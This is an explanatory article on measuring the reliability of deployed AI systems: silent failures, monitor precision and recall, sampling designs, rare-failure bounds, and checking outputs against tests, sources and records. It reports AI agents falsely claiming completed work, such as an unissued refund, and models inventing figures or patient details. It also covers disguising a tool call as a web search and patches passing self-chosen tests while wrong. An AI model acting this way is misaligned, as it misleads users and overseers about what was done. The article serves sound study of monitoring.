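# Monitoring metrics for the reliability and errors of AI systems in production

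## What monitoring a deployed AI system means

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what it does once people rely on it. The system may be a chatbot, a fraud detector or an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools such as databases and booking systems. Its operators want to know how often it fails, in what ways, and whether either is changing. The practice grew out of software operations, where engineers have long watched servers for crashes and slow replies. Operators judge an imperfect check with the same arithmetic that is used for medical tests.

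Developers also test AI systems before release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls these tests common and valuable, but notes that they mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use.

### Why tests before release fall short

Developers tend to test a model on prompts that are difficult, dangerous or known to have caused trouble. This is a sensible way to learn how badly the model can behave, but a poor way to estimate how often it will do so in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared two ways of forecasting whether a given kind of bad output would become more or less common with a new model in the GPT-5 series. One used "challenging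 prompts", which were real user prompts that had tripped up earlier models. The other replayed an ordinary sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replay did so 92% of the time.

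Tests can also be distinguishable from real use. When Williams and colleagues used a detector built on GPT-5.2 to sort recorded runs, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Most of the evaluations were recognizable from exam-style questions and similar formatting cues. If a model behaves differently on such inputs, its test scores will not carry over to real use.

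Replaying real traffic narrows the gap but does not close it. For GPT-5.4, the method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the step as a web search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. Across all 20 tracked behaviours, the forecasts did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's lower limit as about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 500,000 messages is below that limit, but a service handling ten million messages a day would produce twenty such failures a day.

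An AI system's output can also vary from run to run. A language model picks each word at random from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The infrastructure around the model can add to this variation. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one whose effects were so erratic that a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Another bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company responded by extending its quality evaluations to run continuously on production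 systems.

In the spring of 2026, three product changes caused a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One contained a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of a resumed session. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that change got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Users complained, but their complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

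### Silent failures

When conventional software fails, it often crashes, times out or returns an error code. A wrong answer from an AI system usually arrives on time and in the right format, with no technical error. Engineers call this a silent failure. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the simple example of a database query that runs without errors but groups the records by the wrong key. The resulting table looks normal, so the user has little reason to doubt it.

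The fault may begin outside the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes replies from online services that are well formed and carry status 200, the web's code for success, but contain a wrong number. Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested live commercial services from 27 vendors for a related fault by sending them 219 altered queries. Services with software-checkable input rules reported the error in 111 of 111 cases. Where the rules existed only in prose, 44 of 61 queries failed silently, returning a reply that looked just like a valid search with no results. Twelve language models then used these services for ordinary tasks. They detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% they wrongly reported that there was nothing to find, and in another 12% they made up a figure.

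Agents also report work they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, cites an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database held no record of one. In a public benchmark of simulated customer service, such false successes made up 45% of failed tasks in the airline setting and 47% in retail. They made up 3% of failed tasks in telecom, where a simulated customer could independently check the result. Across all 9,876 conversations, there were 616 false successes, or about 6%.

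There is less evidence from real operation. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system, which Wu also built and runs. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. About 70% were discovered when a person noticed something odd in the output, while most of the system's automated checks, including more than 4,000 unit tests, kept passing. In one incident, an error page got into stored data, and the language model turned it into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Because Wu collected only silent failures, the figures show how such failures are discovered but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

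### Service measures and quality measures

Monitoring separates service measures from quality measures because AI systems can fail silently. Service measures describe how the software runs: latency (how long a reply takes), availability (how much of the time the system responds), error codes, and cost per request. Quality measures describe whether the output is correct, relevant and safe, and whether the task got done. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses declines.

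Service measures and output quality can move in opposite directions. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code because long waits made the program appear frozen. Latency improved, and a dashboard with only service measures would have shown only that improvement. But users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

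Service measures are also far easier to collect than quality measures, since software can log the duration and cost of every request. Judging quality requires comparing the output with a reference label, which is the verdict on an output that the operator treats as correct when scoring a system or a monitor.

Reference labels are scarce in production. Some arrive late, as when a lender must wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. Others require an hour of a specialist's time, and many never arrive. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable labels among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended. Naveed and colleagues add that acting on a prediction can destroy the evidence needed to check it. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent. Open-ended output, such as a summary, may have no single right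 answer.

Reference labels can be wrong. Advani sorted failed conversations with a set of text patterns, then had people check 200 of them by hand. The pattern-based and human labels agreed in 91.5% of cases. In the rest, about one in twelve, at least one label was wrong or the case was open to dispute.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor is any procedure that inspects the outputs of a system in use and flags some of them. It might be a keyword rule, a statistical model or a team of reviewers. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of which contain a harmful error, and assume for now that somebody knows which ones. The monitor catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs.

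| | Harmful error | No harmful error | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 990 | 1,590 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 98,010 | 98,410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four standard quantities come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of outputs that have the error: 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the monitor flags: 600 / 1,000, or 60%.
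- Specificity is the share of error-free outputs that the monitor leaves alone: 98,010 / 99,000, or 99%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really contain an error: 600 / 1,590, or about 38%.

A monitor with 99% specificity can be wrong about most of what it flags when good outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, because the few good outputs it flags by mistake can still outnumber the bad ones it catches. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the monitor. With the same recall and specificity, precision would drop to about 6% if prevalence fell to 0.1%, and would be 87% at a prevalence of 10%.

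The monitor's verdict matches the truth on 600 + 98,010 outputs, an agreement rate of 98.6%. That sounds excellent, and yet 400 harmful errors got through. Nearly all of the agreement comes from good outputs that the monitor rightly ignored. A monitor that never flagged anything would score higher still, at 99%, and would miss all 1,000 errors. (Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for agreement that arises by luck.)

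In practice, nobody sees the whole table. The operator sees 1,590 flags, over 50% more than the actual number of errors. If reviewers check every flag correctly, they will confirm 600 errors and miss the other 400. Those are among the 98,410 unflagged outputs, about one in every 246, and the operator can find them only by checking unflagged outputs or waiting for someone to complain.

### A field without settled methods

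An operator might watch more than errors in individual outputs. Rao and colleagues sort the field into six categories, which they derived from three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

| Category | Question it answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Functions, capabilities and features |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Infrastructure components |
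| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Interactions between people and the system |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Points of vulnerability |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Properties with wide downstream effects |

The report acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories are loose. For example, if an agent tells a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't, the error is a functional failure, but the customer's anger falls under human factors.

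The NIST report describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring as still "nascent". One workshop participant said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others asked for standards and could find none. These comments come from people who do the work, but they do not measure how well their monitors perform.

The closest thing to a full count of the work on monitoring deployed AI systems is a review that Naveed and colleagues published in November 2026. They searched academic databases, preprints and the open web, narrowed 7,186 results to 60 sources, and added 34 more by following citations. Of these 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are "gray" literature, which is material published outside academic journals and conferences, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Sixteen sources report practitioners' experience. The other 78 present an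 approach or a tool, and the evidence for them is limited: 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 give an offline or controlled one, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

Those counts call for caution because 42 of the 45 sources without an evaluation are gray literature, such as product pages, where one wouldn't expect a careful experiment. The tools may work well, but buyers have little public evidence to judge them by, especially for generative AI, where vendors' claims dominate. Operators would be prudent to estimate a tool's recall and precision on their own traffic before relying on it. The review divides a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output, and found no source that monitors all five.

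### From trace to action

Monitoring starts with a trace, the full record of one interaction, including messages, tool calls and results. The airline agent's message about the refund looks fine by itself, and the error shows only in the record of what happened in the database. A check then compares the output with a rule, a source document, a later event, or the opinion of a person or another language model. The operator sorts the confirmed errors by type and divides the count of each type by the number of outputs checked, which may be far fewer than the system produced. A dashboard shows these rates beside earlier ones and alerts someone when a rate crosses a chosen threshold. That person looks for the cause and acts, perhaps by undoing a recent change or blocking a type of output.

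Naveed and colleagues divide roughly the same process into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. The extra first stage is easily overlooked, but someone has to decide what counts as an error, and how many are too many, before any check can run. They found that software now handles most detection and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and investigation. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to its cause. Anthropic, for example, needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the session bug in Claude Code, and released the fix on April 10, fifteen days after the faulty change went out.

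## Which outputs get checked, and how rare failures are counted

Careful checks take time or money, so an operator with 100,000 outputs will usually check only a small share of them. The choice of outputs matters as much as the number checked, because a batch that is good for finding failures can give a poor estimate of how often they occur.

### Four ways to choose outputs

A uniform random sample gives every output the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, operators divide the traffic into slices, such as languages or kinds of task, and draw from each at its own rate. They can also take a triggered sample of outputs with a warning sign, such as a monitor's flag, a complaint or an unusually long trace, or audit a random sample of the outputs that the monitor did not flag.

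In the earlier example, the system makes 1,000 harmful errors in 100,000 outputs, and its monitor flags 600 of the errors along with 990 good outputs. The table shows how many errors reviewers would find on average in 1,000 checks under each design if they never made a mistake.

| Design | Errors found in 1,000 checks | Share of checks that find an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform random sample | 10 | 1% |
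| Triggered sample (flagged outputs only) | 377 | 38% |
| Random audit of unflagged outputs | 4 | 0.4% |
| Stratified sample (500 flagged, 500 unflagged) | 191 | 19% |

Only the uniform sample gives the true prevalence of 1% directly. The triggered sample overstates it because the monitor has already removed most of the good outputs. Its error rate of 38% is the monitor's precision. Dividing the 600 flagged errors by all 100,000 outputs understates the prevalence, at 0.6%.

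The uniform sample also has a weakness, because most of the checks go to good outputs. If reviewers find ten errors in 1,000 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is too wide for an operator to tell whether a change to the system had cut the rate by a third.

Triggered samples are useful to teams that are still learning how their product fails. *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers and product managers, lists several ways to find interesting traces: grouping similar ones and picking from each group, looking at extremes such as very slow replies, running a classifier, and following up negative feedback. Each method misses some problems. A classifier mostly finds the kinds its developers already know about, and feedback leaves out those that users don't report. The guide therefore recommends including some random traces in every batch.

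### Correcting a skewed sample

An operator can check suspicious outputs more often than others and still estimate the failure rate correctly, as long as the operator knows each output's chance of being selected. The method, called inverse-probability weighting, counts an output that had a 1 in 200 chance of selection as 200 outputs in the total.

In the stratified sample above, reviewers check 500 of the 1,590 flagged outputs, so each one counts as 1,590 / 500 = 3.18 outputs. They also check 500 of the 98,410 unflagged outputs, so each of those counts as 196.82. Suppose they find 189 errors among the flagged outputs and 2 among the unflagged ones. The raw error rate is 191 / 1,000, or 19.1%. The weighted count is 189 × 3.18 + 2 × 196.82, or about 995 errors in 100,000 outputs, which is just under 1%.

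Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used this method daily for over a year to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The system is more likely to select items that have more views or a higher risk score from a safety model. A small constant in the formula gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. A language model labels the selected items, and the final calculation divides by the selection probabilities. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

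Favouring high-risk items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 10,000 checks and varied the strength of this preference. Selecting in proportion to the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times wider than the proportional version. Low-scoring items were then rarely picked, but any that were had an enormous weight and could dominate the estimate. The effective sample size, a rough measure of how many equally weighted checks would be as informative, fell to about 1% of the actual number, or around 100.

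In another test, making the risk score worse at separating good items from bad ones widened the confidence interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. An operator can therefore use a mediocre risk score for sampling without distorting the estimated rate, though the estimate will be less precise.

### Why recall needs an audit of unflagged outputs

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected for review. If reviewers check only flagged outputs, they cannot estimate recall, because they don't know how many errors the monitor missed. If they confirm 600 errors and the monitor's precision is 38%, its recall could be 100% if the system made 600 errors in total, or 10% if it made 6,000.

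From the stratified sample, reviewers can estimate that the monitor flagged 601 of 995 errors, a recall of 60%, which is correct. But that estimate depends on their having found two errors among 500 unflagged outputs. If they had found one, the estimate would have been 75%, and if they had found four, it would have been 43%. There is also a 13% chance that they would find none and conclude that the monitor misses no errors.

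A bigger audit narrows the recall estimate, but slowly. If reviewers checked every flag and 5,000 unflagged outputs, they would expect to find about 20 missed errors, and the 95% interval for recall would still run from roughly 50% to 71%. If the monitor produces a score rather than just a yes or no, the operator can save work by sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the threshold for a flag, then weighting the results as Pinterest does.

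### What counts as one output

An error rate also depends on whether its denominator counts turns (one reply to one message), whole conversations, or tasks such as booking a flight. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled individual turns and reported their rates per 100,000 turns.

Suppose the 100,000 outputs are replies in 10,000 conversations of ten replies each, and 1,000 of the replies contain an error, a rate of 1% per reply. If the errors all fall in different conversations, 10% of conversations contain one. If they fall in 100 conversations where every reply is wrong, only 1% of conversations do. An operator who knows only the rate per reply can't tell these cases apart.

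A rate can be several times higher when counted per user than per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure distress among users, not model errors, but error rates can depend on the unit in the same way.

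The best unit for counting failures depends on the harm. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company measures rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram by counting views, because a post may be seen a million times or not at all. Similarly, a wrong AI-written help page is a single bad output but could mislead thousands of readers. For an agent, the task is often a more useful unit than the step. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

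The unit also affects the sampling. If an operator picks conversations at random and checks one reply from each, replies from short conversations will be overrepresented. To estimate the failure rate per reply, the operator has to weight each checked reply by the number of replies in its conversation.

### When the checks find no failures

When a failure is rare, the most likely number found in a small sample is zero. Finding none limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

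If failures occur at a rate *p*, one check comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

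The rule assumes a perfect check. If the check catches only 60% of failures, like the monitor in the example, it detects failures at a rate of 0.6*p*, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(0.6*n*), or 5/*n*. The last column below shows how many failures the perfect-check bound would allow at a service with ten million outputs a day.

| Checks, all clean | Upper bound, perfect check | Upper bound, check that catches 60% | Failures a day allowed by the perfect-check bound |
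|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0005% | 30 |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. The question is just as important for AI outputs, because a check that can't recognize a type of failure will find none, however large the sample.

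The rule of three also helps in planning a sample. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share, and had newer OpenAI models write the final reply. They calculate that a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true failure rate were 0.003%, which is the rate the rule gives (3 / 100,000).

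Such bounds apply only to the kind of traffic that was sampled. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little work by agents. The ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues used is more recent, but it excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Finding no failures in that data therefore wouldn't limit how often Codex might delete the wrong file.

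The assumption that replies are independent also often fails. A conversation that goes wrong tends to stay wrong, so an operator learns less from a thousand replies in twenty long conversations than from a thousand replies in separate ones.

### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

The rule of three works for a failure that the operator has already defined. It is harder to rule out failures that nobody has thought of, since an audit may not recognize a new type from a single strange reply. Williams and colleagues dealt with this when they studied GPT-5.4. Before looking at data from the model's release, they preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) the prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT above a certain rate. They set that rate using four numbers:

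- The sample contained about 700,000 items.
- The audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample.
- There would be at most 10 new types.
- The total chance of missing a type above the threshold should be no more than 5%.

Splitting the 5% evenly gives each of the ten possible types a 0.5% chance of being missed. The threshold is then the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times among 700,000 items. Because the number of appearances varies by chance, the expected number has to be well above 10, at about 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000.

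This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for a sample of the same size, 0.43 per 100,000. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences. Even with only one possible type, that requirement would put the threshold at about 2.2 per 100,000.

The audit found no new type of failure, which fits the prediction. But this conclusion assumes that the audit finds every type that occurs at least ten times, and there is little evidence for that. The main evidence is that the audit, run retrospectively on an earlier model, would have caught calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. A model that hid its intentions well would be a much harder test. Even if the assumption holds, a new type of failure just below the threshold could occur about 286 times a day in a service that produces ten million replies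 a day.

### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could sample likely failures more often and then correct for the skew. Other researchers have tried several versions of this idea.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes, so that harmful answers become common. They then collect answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the copy counts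 as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, weights a model's possible answers in the same way that inverse-probability weighting weights an operator's traffic.

With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples for similar accuracy. The experiments also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

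The method requires access to the model's weights, which an operator who rents a model from another company won't have. It also needs a reliable judge of harm and a fixed set of requests, and the results depend heavily on which requests are chosen. For Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings of one request raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when thousands of users ask in their own words.

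In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this variation between requests by estimating, for each request in a test set, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability for any request in a much larger deployment. Their formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In an invented example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the forecast is 10⁻² among 10,000 and 10⁻¹ among 100,000.

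The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for help making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk deserves attention, but too rough to track small changes. To save computing, most tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword rather than of every possible harmful answer.

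Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new uses for it, would break that assumption. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten requests rank highest, and the researchers never tested deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test set. Forecasting from a million checked conversations to several billion would exceed that range.

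A third method needs neither the model's weights nor a set of real requests. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from random numbers, keep those with the most extreme responses, produce variations on them, and repeat. They estimate the probability of a behaviour by multiplying the shares of prompts kept in each round by the share of the last group that shows the behaviour. If a tenth of the prompts are kept in each of three rounds and a fifth of the last group show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. They warn that these probabilities describe the artificial prompts and are not estimates of prevalence in deployment. An operator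 could use them to compare two models under the same conditions, but not to work out how many failures to expect with real users.

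## Verifying outputs against tests, sources and outcomes

After choosing which outputs to check, an operator can verify some of them without relying on anyone's opinion. The operator can run tests on code, compare a claim with its cited source, look up the final state of a database or an order, or wait for a later event, such as a developer undoing a code change. Each check has one of three verification outcomes: confirmed, refuted or not checkable. For instance, an answer that cites nothing is not checkable against its sources.

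| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests on code | The code gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results were right |
| Comparing a claim with its cited source | The source contains the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether the output left out something important |
| Checking the final state of a database or order | The record matches the expected one | Whether the customer wanted that result, and what else the agent changed |
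| Waiting for a later event | Nobody reversed the output within the waiting time | Faults that people missed, fixed in another way or found later |

### Tests on code

Most of the evidence about tests concerns patches, which are code changes meant to fix a reported problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 33 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches. In one experiment, a separate AI tool wrote tests for patches by two older models, and researchers then ran tests they had held back. Of the patches that passed the AI-written tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the held-back tests.

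The system then revised its patches using the results of the AI-written tests. More patches passed, but the shares that failed the held-back tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Revision still helped, since the number of Claude patches that passed both sets rose from 179 to 187. But passing the AI-written tests became weaker evidence, because the system had used those tests to revise the patches.

Newer agents have the same problem. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B had passed a test it chose itself. Even when the agent had chosen the part of the test suite that contained the hidden tests, 28% of its patches failed them.

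Some tests pass whether or not the code has been fixed, so passing them is not evidence that a fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for slow software, found that most of the tests developers accepted along with the fixes also pass on the unfixed code. An operator can catch such tests by first running each new test on the old code, where it should fail.

A failed test doesn't always mean the output is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject a different but valid solution. The software that reads the test results can also be faulty. In an audit that Wu and colleagues describe, repairing that software changed the verdicts on 79 patches in one widely used benchmark.

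It can be hard to tell a wrong patch from an unusual one. Another audit compared 877 passing patches with the human solutions and found suspicious differences in behaviour in 260. Researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not settle the other 51, so the share of incorrect patches in that sample could be anywhere from 29% to 95%. An operator who labelled every case either "confirmed" or "refuted" would hide that uncertainty.

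Tests also don't measure some qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches from agents of 2024 and 2025, partly because of poor code quality. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already adopted. Today's agents are much stronger, so this rejection rate is probably out of date.

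### What "verified" can mean

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only a few. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can prove that a program meets a written specification. The proof does not show that the specification is right or how the program came to meet it.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) used the verifier Dafny to test whether two language models read the same text alike. One model turned the numerical entry criteria of a clinical trial, such as age limits, into a specification. The other wrote a program to decide who was eligible, and Dafny checked whether the program matched the specification. In an early version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents verified on the first attempt. That high rate was weak evidence that the models read the text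 alike, because the shared list left them almost nothing to disagree about.

When each model had to read the text for itself, agreement fell. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, 59% of the documents verified, and with the newest pair of models only 34% did. Across four pairings of models, 144 documents verified, but the label covered three different situations:

- In 142 cases, Maji's further audits found no sign that the agreement was false.
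- In one case, the program simply called the specification and returned its answer, so the two were bound to match.
- In one case, the specification was impossible to satisfy, as if a trial required patients to be both under 18 and over 70.

Only two of the 144 passes were hollow, but the verifier accepted them like the rest. Maji found them by searching each program for a call to the specification and by corrupting the specifications to see whether the verifier would detect the changes.

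Verification could also fail for several reasons. The two models might set contradictory limits, one might miss a criterion that the other included, or errors in the program might stop the verifier from comparing their outputs. It would be better for an operator to count cases with such program errors as uncheckable than as refuted. Since Maji had no human answer key, even when the models agreed, both could have misread the text in the same way.

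Simple documents passed verification far more often. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the verification rate was 79% for specifications with one to three conditions and 15% for those with eight or more. A collection of verified outputs may therefore contain mostly easy cases and provide little information about hard ones.

### Claims and their sources

The simplest way to check a citation is to see whether the quoted passage exists in the source. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, did this for AI-written summaries and comparisons of real public filings. About 93% of the passages cited in the summaries and 92% of those in the comparisons appeared in the filings. A passage can exist and still fail to support the claim, so these figures are upper limits on how many citations were sound. Ahuja first searched converted copies of the filings, and 20% of the apparent citation failures were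 errors caused by the conversion.

Long outputs are harder to verify because a reviewer may have time to check only a few of their claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) treats this as a probability problem. Suppose a report makes 50 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random. The chance of missing both false claims is 45/50 × 44/49, or about 81%. If 80% of 50-claim reports are free of errors and the rest have two false claims each, passing the check raises the chance that a report is error-free from 80% to only 83%.

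### Three AI medical scribes

An AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, so a reviewer can check the note against a transcript. In August 2026, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 102 came from existing research collections, some with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two versions of each note, giving 565 notes in all.

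A language model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then reviewed each one, with instructions to reject it if they could find any defensible reason, and a third model settled disagreements. They upheld 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

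| Error type | Errors upheld | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Wrong content | 207 | 33.5% | A heart test still to be arranged appears as already done |
| Added content | 181 | 29.3% | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% | The doctor's stated diagnosis is missing |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% | Text appears under the wrong heading |
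| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% | – |

The largest cluster, 111 errors, concerned allergies and medication. Another 93 errors involved invented patient identities. In one, the patient's name was inaudible and the scribe supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Access to patient records, which the products lacked, might have prevented some of these errors. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The error counts are less reliable than the counts of notes with errors, because several searches could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 errors counted represent about 265 distinct ones.

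They then tested how much the reviewers' instructions affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and had the stricter of the two models review them again. This time they told it to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same. The share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97%, and the share of proposed errors upheld from 9% to 79%.

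The share of notes flagged also depended on the model. Under the strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 flagged 28% of the notes and GPT-5.5 flagged 55%.

There is some evidence that the strict standard is too strict, though neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate. Two clinicians who did not know the models' decisions judged 32 of 33 upheld errors to be genuine, along with all 13 of the rejected errors they saw. Those 13 were among the rejected errors the models had rated most important, and the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown, so their judgments only weakly support any particular figure.

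The standard also changed which errors were most common. In the full audit, the strict reviewers upheld 32% of the proposed errors in doses and other values but only 6% of the omissions. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but they have to judge for themselves which facts belong in a note. In the 115 notes, reviewers upheld 4% of the proposed misplaced-text errors under the strict instruction and 89% under the lenient one. An operator who rewrites the review instructions or switches to a new reviewing model should therefore recheck some old outputs with the new setup before concluding that the system has changed.

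### The final state of a database or order

System records are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. A simple database search would have found no record of the $686 refund that the airline agent announced.

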